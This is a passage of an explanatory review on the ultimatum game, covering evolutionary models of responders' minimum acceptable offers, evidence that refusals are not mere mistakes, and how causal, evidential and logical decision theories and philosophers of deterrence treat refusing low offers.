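Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, find that the results of Gale and colleagues and of Rand and colleagues come mainly from how the models introduce new policies. Both models draw each newcomer's policy uniformly from the whole range. In Rand and colleagues' model, newcomers' minimums therefore average 0.5, whatever the population is like. Selection keeps pushing minimums towards 0, so newcomers nearly always raise the population's average.

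Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these jumps with changes of at most 0.1 in either direction, which makes a rise as likely as a fall except near the ends of the range. Average offers and minimums dropped considerably. Restoring them in Gale and colleagues' model took a much higher mutation rate. Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate the original version with a rate of 0.15 and their own with a rate of 0.75.

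In their version of Rand and colleagues' model, offers still rise if selection is weak enough, but they think this explains little. Offers and minimums drift over the whole range and average 0.5 without selection, and stay near 0 when selection is strong. Some intermediate strength will therefore match any average below 0.5 that an experiment finds.

Other features of the simulations then fit the experiments badly. With an intensity of selection of 0.001, earning 0.5 more than somebody else makes an individual only about 0.05% more likely to reproduce. When mutations are also rare, nearly everyone in the population has the same policy at any one time, but that policy changes greatly over time. In experiments, people in the same population differ a lot, and much more than populations differ from one another. Offers and minimums in the simulations are also almost unrelated, so the average offer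 is below the average minimum nearly as often as above it.

### What responders say they will accept

In a model where refusing brings no benefit, mistakes can keep some high minimums in the population, but lower ones always earn at least as much. Such a model therefore also predicts that the most common minimum is 0 and that higher minimums are steadily rarer.

To test this, Akdeniz and van Veelen pooled eight experiments in which responders said in advance which offers they would accept. More responders had minimums between 25% and 50% of the sum than below 25%. This contradicts the prediction of both original models and of the versions with small mutations.

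They also tested whether responders might be selfish people who make mistakes, but make costly ones less often. Such responders would accept an offer of nothing half the time, since accepting and refusing leave them equally well off, and would accept any positive offer more often than that. In data from eleven experiments in which responders answered actual offers, people accepted offers of nothing less than half the time, and they refused a range of low positive offers more often than they accepted them.

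These results are strong evidence that mistakes alone don't explain refusals. They don't show that visibility is what makes refusing beneficial, since repeated dealings or small groups could also do so. Akdeniz and van Veelen add that the usual experimental subjects, from rich Western countries, may have unusually high minimum acceptable offers. In earlier work comparing 15 populations, the offers that earned proposers the most were relatively high among American students and people in rural Missouri.

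### How much visibility is enough?

Akdeniz and van Veelen also built a version of Nowak and colleagues' model. The proposer knows the responder's minimum with a fixed probability, and otherwise knows nothing about her. Each individual has a minimum, an offer they make when they don't know the responder's minimum, and the highest minimum they will match when they do. All three evolve through small mutations.

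As visibility increases from zero, average minimums rise because informed proposers make better offers to responders with high minimums. Offers to strangers rise too, since uninformed proposers meet more people who would refuse a low offer. A modest advantage for visible punishers can therefore lead to sizeable offers even when proposers know nothing about the responder. This also protects responders with low minimums.

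When proposers can see the minimum a responder will accept, they do best by matching it as long as that leaves them something, so the responder effectively makes the offer. The reverse could happen if proposers were visibly committed to a maximum offer. Akdeniz and van Veelen think that minimums stay below one half in practice because committing is easier for proposers than for responders.

Their model takes visibility as given, but people have reasons to influence it. A proposer wants to know the lowest offer the responder will accept, while the responder wants it known only if it is high.

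*Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* lets players pay to find out whether somebody has recently punished, and finds that deterrence can evolve this way. In the minigame, suppose it costs a proposer 0.1 to learn whether a responder is a punisher. Without checking, he makes everyone the greedy offer if fewer than 5% are punishers, and the fair offer if more than 90% are. In between, he pays to check and is fair only to those who punish, which gives punishers their advantage. They grow to about 90% of the population, and if their share falls below that, proposers start checking again. But punishers must first get past 5%, and until then refusing greedy offers only costs them money.

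### Opponents who learn

Opponents don't need to see in advance that an agent will punish if they can learn from being punished. *Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) studies a repeated game between a thief, who can steal, and a victim, who can punish him at a cost to herself. Either player may behave rigidly or adjust to experience.

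Suppose that stealing moves 2 from the victim to the thief, and that punishing lowers the victim's payoff by 1 and the thief's by 3. If the victim always punishes, the thief loses 1 overall each time he steals, so a thief who learns will stop. If the thief always steals, the victim loses 3 when she punishes and 2 when she doesn't, so a victim who learns will stop punishing. Whichever of them never adjusts will therefore get their way if the other one learns. If neither adjusts, the thief loses 1 and the victim loses 3 with every theft.

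There are two opposite equilibria. In one, victims always punish and thieves learn whom to leave alone. In the other, thieves always steal and victims learn to put up with it. Using evolutionary analysis, simulations and an experiment with people, Morris and colleagues show that the way players learn determines which equilibrium evolves.

Learning is harder for the victim in this game than for the thief. The thief is punished right after he steals. The victim loses utility as soon as she punishes, but any benefit comes later, when the thief decides not to steal. A victim who judges punishment by its immediate results will give it up before it has worked. If she wants to punish thieves for its own sake, she keeps going long enough to teach them not to steal.

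An earlier study, *Flexible theft and resolute punishment* (MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman, 2014), produced this outcome in simulations. The agents used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much reward each action leads to. An agent's objective rewards determined how often it reproduced, but the subjective rewards that guided its learning could evolve. The study thus applied the indirect evolutionary approach to agents that learn.

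The agents typically evolved such a strong taste for punishing thieves that experience couldn't remove it. They also evolved an aversion to theft, but it was weak enough that they could learn to steal from victims who didn't punish. People in an experiment also adjusted how much they stole but kept punishing. The simulations show that evolution could produce this pattern, though the people may also have learned to punish during their lives.

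Similar biases evolve in other contests. *Learning, exploitation and bias in games*, which includes a model of animals fighting over a resource, finds that learners need some kind of bias to avoid exploitation, such as overestimating the value of the resource or their chance of winning it. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) models competition in small groups. It finds that evolution often leads to a level of bias at which individuals with more or less bias do better, so members of the population then evolve different levels of bias.

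### Can people recognise a punisher?

Frank's argument requires that strangers can tell in advance who will get angry, and that angry people punish. Van Leeuwen, Noussair and colleagues (2018) tested both assumptions in *Predictably angry*. They photographed responders before telling them about the ultimatum game, and filmed them with webcams while they played it. They then showed other people pairs of photos. Each pair showed one responder who had refused a low offer and one who had accepted.

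In the working paper, Noussair, Offerman and colleagues (2014) report that observers did better than chance at identifying the person who had refused, especially when the low offer had made that person angry. This supports both assumptions, because anger went with refusing and people's faces showed some sign of it beforehand.

But the observers knew that exactly one of the two people had refused, whereas a proposer sees one person and has to decide how much to offer. A weak clue may not change his offer. Suppose that 55% of punishers look hot-tempered and 45% of other people do, which would let observers pick the right photo 55% of the time. If a proposer in the minigame thinks that 20% of responders are punishers, seeing a hot-tempered face raises this to only 23%, and he still makes the greedy offer. The face affects his offer only if he previously thought that between about 29% and 38%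 of responders were punishers. When proposers can adjust their offers in small steps, a weak clue could still earn a punisher slightly more.

An angry expression during bargaining may make it easier to see that an agent will punish. *The Commitment Function of Angry Facial Expressions* describes an ultimatum game in which proposers read a demand and watched a film clip of an angry or a neutral face. They offered more after seeing the angry face if the demand was for 70% of the money. The expression made no difference if the demand was for an even split, which was believable anyway. Since a film clip was enough to raise offers, a responder who could act angry convincingly would also have gained.

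## How does the answer depend on the agent's decision theory?

Suppose a responder is offered $2 out of $10. She cares only about her own money, is not bound by a contract, and will never meet the proposer again, so anger, envy, and the hope of better offers later give her no reason to refuse. She accepts under causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). Under logical decision theory (LDT), she may refuse if the proposer chose his offer by predicting how she would answer.

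### What would happen if she refused?

To compare accepting with refusing, the responder has to imagine doing something she may not do. There is more than one way to imagine it, as Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* illustrates with two sentences about the Kennedy assassination. "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, somebody else did" is true, because we know that somebody shot him. "If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, somebody else would have" is probably false. We judge the first sentence by treating Oswald's innocence as news and revising our beliefs about the past, and the second by keeping the past fixed and asking what would have followed.

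Under CDT, the responder reasons as in the "hadn't" sentence. She imagines changing her answer while holding fixed everything it can't affect. The offer is $2 either way, so she would get $2 if she accepted and nothing if she refused. The proposer has already made his prediction, so it doesn't affect this comparison.

LDT also uses counterfactuals, but the responder imagines her decision procedure giving a different answer to a $2 offer, as Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) propose in *Functional Decision Theory*. If the proposer worked out her procedure's answer before choosing his offer, a different answer would have changed his prediction and perhaps led him to offer more.

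Under EDT, the responder treats her own answer as evidence about the offer, which can make her refuse if she answers before seeing it. Suppose the proposer has predicted her answer and sealed either $5 or $2 in an envelope. Before opening it, she must write down whether she would accept $2. If he predicts well, writing "refuse" is good evidence that the envelope contains $5, so she writes "refuse". A CDT responder writes "accept", because her answer can't change what is in the envelope.

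The envelope game works like Newcomb's problem, the standard case in which CDT and EDT disagree. An agent can take either a closed box alone or the box and a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the $1,000. An EDT agent leaves the $1,000, and a CDT agent takes both.

In the ultimatum game, however, the responder sees the offer first. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, explain why this matters, using a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An agent's choice is evidence about what the predictor foresaw, but the prediction affects the agent's winnings only through what the predictor put in the box. Once the agent sees the contents, its choice is no further evidence about them. Similarly, once a responder has seen a $2 offer,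 refusing it can't be evidence that the offer was $5. Yudkowsky concludes that an EDT responder would accept even $1, and that an EDT proposer who knew this would offer $1.

How the theories differ therefore depends on when the responder decides how to answer a $2 offer. The table assumes that the proposer can offer only $5 or $2, that he predicts her answer well, and that she must stick to her decision. "Refuse" means refusing often enough to deter him from offering $2.

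| When she settles her answer | CDT | EDT | LDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before he predicts it | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| After he predicts it, before she sees the offer | Accept | Refuse | Refuse |
| After she sees the $2 | Accept | Accept | Refuse |

### Choosing a policy before updating

An LDT responder refuses in the last row only if she evaluates whole policies without first updating on the offer. Let *y* be the probability with which her policy accepts $2, and suppose that it always accepts $5. The policy is worth

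5 · P($5 given the policy) + 2*y* · P($2 given the policy)

If she updates on the offer first, the probability of $2 becomes 1 and the value is 2*y*, which is highest when she always accepts. If she doesn't update, both terms remain, and a lower *y* costs her money when the offer is $2 but can also make $5 more likely. She then finds the best policy and follows it whatever the offer is, which decision theorists call "updateless" choice.

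MacDermott and colleagues separate whether an agent updates on what it observes from which kind of dependence it considers. An agent may consider evidence, physical causes or logical dependence, and may or may not update before choosing, which gives six possible theories. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the three theories that update take the $1,000, and the other three leave it. The theories split the same way in the ultimatum game. Even an updateless form of CDT refuses $2, as long as the proposer's prediction is a physical effect of the responder's policy.

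So in the ordinary case, an LDT responder refuses because she chooses a policy without updating. Logical dependence matters when her policy has no physical effect on the prediction, for instance because the proposer studied an identical copy of her.

### How accurate must the prediction be?

Suppose the proposer predicts the responder's policy with probability *r* and makes whichever offer is more profitable for him. Otherwise he offers $2 regardless of her policy.

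If she always accepts $2, he always offers it and she gets $2. If she always refuses it, she gets $5 when he predicts her policy and nothing when he doesn't, which averages 5*r*. Always refusing is therefore better than always accepting when *r* is above 0.4.

She can do better by sometimes accepting. He keeps $8 if she accepts $2, so he prefers to offer $5 as long as she accepts $2 with a probability below 5/8. If she accepts just under 5/8 of the time, she averages about

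5*r* + (1 − *r*) × 2 × 5/8 = 1.25 + 3.75*r*

This is more than $2 when *r* is above 0.2.

| Probability *r* that he predicts her policy | Always accept $2 | Always refuse $2 | Accept $2 just under 5/8 of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.62 |
| 0.3 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $2.37 |
| 0.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $3.12 |
| 0.9 | $2.00 | $4.50 | $4.62 |

An LDT responder who knows these numbers accepts every $2 offer if *r* is below 0.2 and refuses slightly more than three in eight of them if *r* is higher. CDT and EDT responders who can't commit beforehand get $2 whatever *r* is.

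These thresholds assume that the proposer's failures always hurt a responder who refuses and never help one who accepts. Suppose instead that he guesses whether she always accepts or always refuses $2, and is right with probability *p*. If he is wrong about a responder who always accepts, he offers her $5, so she averages 5 − 3*p* dollars. A responder who always refuses averages 5*p* dollars. Refusing is then better only if *p* is above 5/8.

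If the offer doesn't depend on the responder's policy, *r* is 0 and an LDT responder accepts. A commenter on *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game*, an essay that defends refusing low offers, gives the example of a "5%-Bot" that offers 5% of the money without thinking, so refusing would never have made it offer more. Yudkowsky likewise thinks it would be absurd to turn down a field because it yields an unfair amount of grain. An LDT responder also accepts $2 if the experimenter has forbidden the proposer to offer more. People in experiments are also more likely to accept $2 under that restriction.

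### Taking $9 from a causal proposer

If an LDT responder can work out how the proposer will react to each of her policies, she may be able to take nearly everything, and LDT doesn't tell her to ask for a fair share instead. Yudkowsky describes an LDT responder that gets nearly everything by searching for proofs. Suppose offers are in whole dollars and the proposer is a CDT agent who can predict her policy exactly.

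The responder first looks for a proof that some policy would get her $10. She finds none, since a proposer who has to give up everything gains nothing by agreeing. She then looks for a policy that gets her $9, and considers refusing every smaller offer. Under this policy, the proposer would get nothing if he offered between $1 and $8, and $1 if he offered $9. Because he is a CDT agent, he treats her policy as something he can't change, and offers $9. She can prove that he will, so she adopts the policy.

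If two programs simulated each other, each would have to simulate the other simulating it, and neither would ever finish. Programs that search for proofs about each other can avoid this. According to Arbital, researchers have run such programs in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Two different programs can prove enough about each other to cooperate.

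An agent using proof search takes "my procedure gives this answer" as an extra premise and derives what would follow. This sometimes gives strange results, because the agent is reasoning about an answer its procedure won't give. Soares and Fallenstein discuss proof search and a graph-based method in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, but neither has become a complete theory. MacDermott and colleagues point out that nobody can yet say how an LDT agent could discover by observation and experiment what depends logically on its procedure. The $9 example avoids the problem by assuming that the responder already knows how the proposer predicts her.

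An LDT proposer can exploit a CDT or EDT responder in the same way, by offering $1 because he knows she will accept it.

| Proposer | Responder | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT | CDT or EDT | $1 |
| LDT | CDT or EDT | $1 |
| CDT or EDT | LDT | $9 |
| LDT | LDT | No agreed answer |

The responder can prove that she will get $9 only because a CDT proposer gives in to whatever policy he faces. An LDT proposer also chooses how to react to her policies. If he would give in to a demand for $9, she has a reason to make it, so he may prefer a policy of offering $1 whatever she demands. Her best reply to that policy is to accept $1. Each agent's best policy therefore depends on the other's, and nothing in the theory determines whose policy comes first. If each tries to commit first, both may end up with nothing. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution.

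Two agents with the same decision procedure don't have to split the money equally. *Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* argues that a player who commits to an extreme demand should expect the other to have done the same, which would leave both with nothing. This is a reason to avoid incompatible demands, but it doesn't rule out compatible unequal ones. Suppose both players use the same procedure and are equally likely to be in either role. If the procedure offers $2 as proposer and accepts $2 as responder, each player gets $8 half the time and $2 the other half, for an average of $5, the same as with equal splits. A commenter on the essay makes the related point that a single algorithm controlling both players would choose an 80–20 split if it preferred one.

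Two LDT agents may not use the same procedure. DiGiovanni (2023) points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that agents who accept the same decision theory can still model a bargaining problem differently or pay attention to different evidence about each other. If they do, one agent's decision to make a fair demand doesn't determine what the other will do.

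### Commitment by a causal responder

A CDT responder who foresees the game can also get $5 by binding herself in advance to refuse $2, because this causes the proposer to predict a refusal. The same reasoning applies to Newcomb's problem, where the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers it uncontroversial that an agent who can bind itself before the prediction should do so.

In the two-offer game with an *r* of 0.9, a binding policy of always refusing $2 is worth $4.50 on average, so a CDT responder would pay up to $2.50 for it in advance. If a $2 offer arrives anyway, she would pay up to $2 to be released from the policy. Arbital calls this kind of reversal incoherent and gives the example of a CDT agent who pays $10 for a gunman to enforce a commitment and another $10 to make him leave. An LDT agent makes neither payment. A defender of CDT can reply that the two payments don't conflict,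 because the first improves the offer and the second can't make it worse.

A commitment helps a CDT responder only if it can affect the prediction. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) mention a predictor who relies on the agent's DNA at birth. No later commitment could influence that prediction, so a CDT agent has no reason to make one.

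Soares and Fallenstein (2015) develop this point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* with an example of blackmail. A similar case can arise in the ultimatum game. Suppose the responder is a program. The proposer copies it on Monday, it can rewrite itself on Tuesday, and the proposer chooses his offer on Wednesday by studying the copy.

If she is a CDT agent, she reasons on Tuesday that nothing she does can affect the copy. If the copy would refuse $2, she will get $5 anyway. If it would accept, she will be offered $2 and will do better if she is free to take it. So she leaves herself unchanged. The copy reasons the same way, and the proposer sees this and offers $2. If she expects this, she would pay up to $2 to stop somebody from turning her into an agent that refuses.

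An LDT responder reasons that the copy will reach the same conclusion she does. If she decides to refuse, so does the copy, and the proposer offers $5. An updateless CDT agent still accepts, because changing her own policy on Tuesday has no physical effect on the copy.

### A responder who might be the prediction

If the proposer predicts the responder's answer by simulating her, the responder might be the simulation. She could then have a causal reason to refuse, since her answer might determine the real offer. Cooper and colleagues calculate that in Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent that thinks it is equally likely to be real or simulated expects $499,500 more from leaving the $1,000 than from taking it.

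For example, suppose the proposer tosses a coin. If it lands heads, he simulates the responder being offered $2, then offers the real responder $5 if the simulation refused and $2 if it accepted. If it lands tails, he offers her $2 without simulating her. A CDT responder who sees a $2 offer can't tell whether she is real or simulated, and either way she wants the real responder to get as much money as possible.

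If she plans to refuse, she could be seeing the $2 offer in the simulation after heads or in reality after tails, with equal probability. Refusing is worth $5 in the simulation and nothing in reality, so it averages $2.50. Accepting is worth nothing in the simulation, because the real responder would still follow the plan and refuse the offer. It is worth $2 in reality, so it averages $1, and she sticks to refusing.

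If she plans to accept, she could be seeing $2 in the simulation, in reality after heads, or in reality after tails. Cooper and colleagues use a rule that gives each a probability of one third. Refusing is then worth about $1.67 on average and accepting is worth $2, so she sticks with her plan.

Both plans are consistent with CDT, but refusing is worth $2.50 in advance and accepting only $2. This matches Cooper and colleagues' proof that, under certain conditions, the best advance policy is among those a CDT agent can settle on. The proof doesn't guarantee that the agent will settle on that policy.

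These results also require the prediction to change smoothly with the agent's policy. They don't cover a proposer who calculates the responder's exact chance of accepting and raises the offer from $2 to $5 when that chance falls below 5/8. When predictions jump like this, in some cases no reasonable way of assigning probabilities makes CDT agree with the best advance policy.

### Preferences and procedures

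An angry CDT responder and an LDT responder who cares only about money may both refuse $2, but for different reasons. If the CDT responder expected $5, her frustration is $3. Under simple anger, accepting gives her a utility of 2 − 24θ, where θ is her anger sensitivity and 24 is her frustration times the $8 the proposer would keep. Refusing gives her 0, so she refuses if θ is above 1/12, whether or not her policy affected the offer. The LDT responder refuses only because a policy of refusing leads to better offers.

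The table compares them with a CDT responder who cares only about money and committed herself when it was worth doing. It assumes that θ is high enough for the angry responder to refuse when she expected $5, and that *r* is above 0.4 when the proposer predicts policies.

| Situation when $2 arrives | Angry CDT responder | LDT responder without anger | CDT responder who could commit earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
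| He predicts policies, and she expected $5 | Refuses | Refuses just over 3/8 of the time | Does what she committed to |
| He predicts policies, and she expected $2 | Accepts | Refuses just over 3/8 of the time | Does what she committed to |
| He could offer only $2, but she expected $5 | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts unless her commitment covers this case |
| He studied a copy made before she could commit | Refuses if she expected $5 | Refuses just over 3/8 of the time | Accepts |

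The angry responder would accept in the third situation if her anger depended on blaming the proposer's behaviour, since he couldn't have offered more. Blame makes anger more like LDT here, because both depend on whether the proposer had a better alternative. They still differ when he could have offered more but wouldn't have done so whatever her policy was. For example, a proposer who always offers $2 out of habit is free to offer $5, so a responder who expected more may blame him and refuse. An LDT responder accepts, because no policy of hers would have changed his habit.

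An LDT responder also has to estimate *r* and work out how often to refuse, whereas anger can make a responder refuse without any calculation. If she overestimates *r*, she turns down money for no benefit.

### Does this dependence occur in real bargaining?

DiGiovanni argues that real problems in which CDT and LDT recommend different acts are less common than supporters of LDT believe. One argument he criticizes is Nate Soares's claim that people constantly reveal how they make decisions, for example through their expressions, and that others treat them accordingly.

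Suppose proposers offer more to people who look stubborn. Stubbornness affects both how people look and how often they refuse, so people who refuse low offers tend to receive better ones. But a responder usually has some idea of how stubborn she is. Given what she knows about herself, she may learn nothing more about how she looked to the proposer from her decision to refuse this offer. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence. If she resolved beforehand to be stubborn and it showed in her face, the resolution caused the better offer, so a CDT agent could have made the same resolution.

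A commenter on the essay objects that trying to look unwilling to back down is different from being unwilling. Arbital similarly argues that people who were good enough at reading others would ignore a controlled expression. DiGiovanni answers that becoming the kind of person who doesn't back down means acquiring a habit, and that acquiring it causally influences other people. The commenter is right that a responder may need to be truly willing to refuse, but a habit or a feeling can make her willing without LDT.

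LDT can recommend refusing even when the proposer's predictions are imperfect. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a program whose programmers can predict it with 90% accuracy, and in the two-offer game an *r* of just over 0.2 is enough. But the prediction must change with the responder's policy, and a high rate of correct guesses doesn't mean that *r* is high. If 90% of people refuse $2, a proposer who always predicts refusal is right 90% of the time. He would make the same prediction for any responder, so his offer doesn't depend on her procedure and *r* is 0.

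This is easier to imagine if the bargainers are programs that can read each other's code, and DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with how advanced AI systems would bargain. But he points out that reading code is a causal process. A CDT agent can submit a program that makes conditional commitments, such as cooperating only with programs identical to it. In the ultimatum game, it could submit a program that refuses $2. The proposer reads the program before making his offer, so the offer is an effect of the agent's decision to submit it.

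### Can causal commitment replace LDT?

One reply to DiGiovanni is that making a commitment takes resources and has to be done in time. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, argues that an agent using functional decision theory, a form of LDT, gets the benefits of commitment without using those resources or needing an earlier opportunity. But other people must still be able to predict what the agent will do. If the proposer doesn't know the responder's decision procedure, the responder may need a visible contract whichever theory she follows.

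Commenters on DiGiovanni's essay also argue that if CDT agents do well by turning themselves into LDT agents, then LDT is the better theory. DiGiovanni replies that a CDT agent needs to imitate LDT only where its commitment influences what others do. CDT and LDT agents still differ where the commitment has no such influence, such as when the proposer copied the responder before she could commit.

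Counterfactual mugging shows why the agent's decision theory might matter. A predictor tosses a coin and asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay the $100 after tails. A commenter notes that a CDT agent would commit to paying if it could do so before the toss, because it has an even chance of gaining $10,000. DiGiovanni agrees that committing can be worthwhile in such cases, but he is concerned with an agent that learns of the arrangement only after losing the toss. An LDT agent still pays, and if it meets only such losing cases, it ends up with less money than an agent that keeps the $100.

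The commenter's argument works if an agent is equally likely to meet the winning and losing sides. Similarly, a policy of refusing $2 pays for an LDT responder if she meets enough proposers who offer $5 because they predict that policy. If she never meets such proposers, her refusals only cost her money.

### Would selection favour LDT?

Topper tested functional decision theory (FDT) against CDT in simulations where agents that earned more were more likely to reproduce. One simulation used the transparent version of Newcomb's problem and started with 3,000 agents, half of each kind, and a predictor that was right 99% of the time. The FDT agents quickly took over the population. When Topper varied the rewards and the predictor's accuracy at random, they quickly took over in three of six runs, with accuracy as low as about 69%. When leaving the smaller reward isn't worthwhile, FDT agents take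 it, as CDT agents do, so both earn the same.

The CDT agents in these simulations could not commit themselves before the prediction. Had they been able to do so without losing utility, they could have earned as much as the functional agents. So Topper's result is evidence that being predictable in the right way can benefit an agent, but not that selection would favour LDT over a CDT agent that plans ahead. The simulations also gave the functional agents correct information about how well others could predict them.

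DiGiovanni finds no clear selection pressure in favour of LDT. He accepts that LDT agents do better by LDT's own standard of expected utility, but denies that this shows they would acquire more resources in practice. He thinks selection favours agents whose observable traits lead others to treat them well. Such agents need not make sacrifices that nobody could have observed or predicted.

He also cites results from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Bell and colleagues showed in 2021 that, under some assumptions, certain learning methods can settle only on a policy that the agent still judges best when it assumes it is following that policy. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent takes both the closed box and the $1,000.

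A responder who learned only from what happened after each $2 offer would face the same difficulty. She would get $2 each time she accepted and nothing when she refused, so she would learn to accept, even if proposers predicted her policy and offered $5 to responders who would refuse $2. Selection based on total earnings could favour refusing in the same population, because those earnings would include the $5 offers.

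## Is it rational to carry out the punishment once deterrence has failed?

Suppose a responder who cares only about money intends to refuse $2 out of $10. Nine proposers in ten can tell that she means it and offer her $5, so she gets $4.50 on average, while a responder who would accept $2 gets $2. But now she meets the one in ten who misreads her and offers $2. Refusing can't change his offer, the two will never meet again, and nobody else will learn what she did. She had good reason to adopt the policy of refusing, but philosophers disagree about whether she has any reason to refuse now.

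They worked out many of the arguments during the Cold War, when the punishment in question was nuclear retaliation.

### The paradox of deterrence

Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, describes a country that can probably prevent a nuclear attack only by intending to retaliate, because its enemy would detect a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliation would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka argues that it can be right to form this intention even though it would be wrong to carry it out. Most intentions matter only because they lead to acts, but this one can also deter the enemy, in which case the country never has to retaliate.

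Kavka states the paradox mainly in moral terms, but a similar one arises from self-interest. A small country may deter an invasion by being disposed to resist even when that would be suicidal. In the same way, the responder gains by intending to refuse $2 but loses $2 if she actually refuses.

Kavka also argues that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention to retaliate. An agent can rationally intend an act only if she is disposed to do it because of the reasons she sees for doing it. The responder sees good reasons to have the intention, but none to refuse once the proposer has offered the $2. She can vow to refuse, but she knows she will have no reason to keep the vow.

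The responder could still try to become somebody who wants to refuse. Kavka compares this to a lazy student who enrols at a fine college hoping to pick up the other students' habits. An agent who already has a useful flaw may even do wrong by curing it. So on Kavka's reasoning, the responder may do well to make herself vindictive before she meets any proposers, but if she still cares only about money when she is offered the $2, she should take it.

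Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, calls this view "agent-irrationalism" because it implies that anyone who sincerely intends to retaliate must be irrational in some way. Kroon thinks it may be the dominant view but rejects it. He argues that a fully rational agent can intend to retaliate while knowing that retaliation would be irrational. The responder could then intend to refuse the $2 without changing her character, though refusing it would still be a mistake.

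### Can an intention make the act rational?

In 1984, the philosopher David Gauthier argued that if the intention is rational, so is carrying it out. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs the argument. Applied to the $2 offer, it goes like this:

1. It is rational to form an intention if doing so gives the agent the highest expected utility.
2. Intending to refuse $2 does this for the responder, so it is rational for her to intend it.
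3. She can't rationally intend an act that it would be irrational to do.
4. Refusing $2 must therefore be rational, unless something has happened that she didn't allow for when she formed the intention.

The responder had allowed for a $2 offer, since she knew that one proposer in ten would misread her. Gauthier therefore thinks she should refuse it. He adds that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Dworkin (1985) similarly holds in *Nuclear Intentions* that carrying out a legitimate threat needs no separate justification.

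But the argument also works in reverse. If refusing $2 is irrational, and she can't rationally intend an irrational act, then she can't rationally intend to refuse, however much the intention would earn her. MacIntosh credits the philosopher Mark Vorobej with a similar objection. Vorobej grants that an act is rational if it comes from the most profitable disposition. But a disposition to refuse $2 is the most profitable one only until the offer is made. After that, the most profitable disposition is to accept, so she should switch if she can choose again.

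Gauthier argues that the responder already counted the cost of a failed threat when she formed the intention to punish, so counting it again would be a mistake. MacIntosh disagrees because the responder's situation has changed. Before the offer, the intention could win her $5 or cost her $2, but now that the threat has failed, it can only cost her $2.

MacIntosh also considers whether the intention could give her a reason to refuse. It might be like a promise to herself, but she doesn't care about keeping promises. It might mean that she has stopped thinking about the question, but she has good reason to start again, since that would get her $2. Or it might work like an automatic switch that makes her refuse regardless of what she wants, but then she wouldn't be choosing to refuse.

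MacIntosh's solution is for the responder to change what she wants. If caring only about money leads to low offers, it is rational by her present preferences to acquire new ones that would make her rather refuse $2 than accept it. MacIntosh later applies the same idea to promises, arguing that a prisoner who would benefit from promising to cooperate must come to care more about keeping promises than about a short sentence.

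Acquiring a preference for refusing avoids Vorobej's objection. A responder who now wants to refuse has no reason to change back, because that would lead her to accept, which she doesn't want to do. The preference works like anger, except that she acquires it because it pays. But this doesn't help a responder who still cares only about money when the $2 offer arrives.

### Why Gauthier changed his mind

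In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdraws the argument for single threats but keeps it for many promises. He now asks whether an agent who carries out a commitment ends up better off than if she had never made one.

In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a rich scholar will pay somebody a million dollars at midnight if he believes that they intend to drink a toxin the next morning. The toxin would make them ill for a day. He is very good at judging intentions, and the payment doesn't depend on whether they go on to drink it. Kavka thinks drinking the toxin would be irrational, because by morning the money has already arrived or failed to arrive. Gauthier thinks it would be rational, because a person who forms the intention and drinks the toxin ends up with a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than having neither.

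In another example, a farmer needs help with his harvest next week and offers to help his neighbour a week later. He is about to retire to Florida, so he would lose nothing by breaking his word. In Gauthier's numbers, he gets 5 if neither helps, 8 if both help, and 10 if he accepts help and doesn't return it. Keeping his word leaves him 2 worse off than breaking it, but 3 better off than if he had been unable to give it.

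The responder's threat fails this test.

| Commitment | Result without it | Result of carrying it out |
|---|---|---|
| Drink the toxin | No money, no illness | $1 million and a day's illness |
| Return the neighbour's help | 5 | 8 |
| Refuse a $2 offer | $2 | $0 |

Unlike a farmer, who has to keep his promise when it has worked, a responder has to carry out her threat when it has failed. Once she gets the $2 offer, she knows that making the threat did her no good, even if it was a sensible gamble. Gauthier concludes that refusing would be irrational. It follows that a rational responder who knows this can't sincerely intend to refuse, so she also loses the $5 offers that the intention would have brought her. Gauthier accepts that a rational agent can't form some intentions that would be profitable.

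The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that returning the neighbour's help will leave the farmer with 0 instead of 8. Promising still looks worthwhile, since he can expect 6.4 with the neighbour's help and would get 5 without it. But if he is unlucky, keeping his word leaves him worse off than if he had never given it. He could promise to help only if he is lucky, but his neighbour would do better to refuse that arrangement.

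To allow for such risks, Gauthier lets an agent judge a commitment as part of a wider policy. Suppose the responder adopts a policy of refusing $2 and meets ten proposers. Nine offer her $5 and one offers her $2. If she refuses the $2, she ends up with $45. Without the policy, she would have accepted $2 from all ten and ended up with $20. On Gauthier's revised view, refusing is therefore rational, even though she would have $47 if she accepted.

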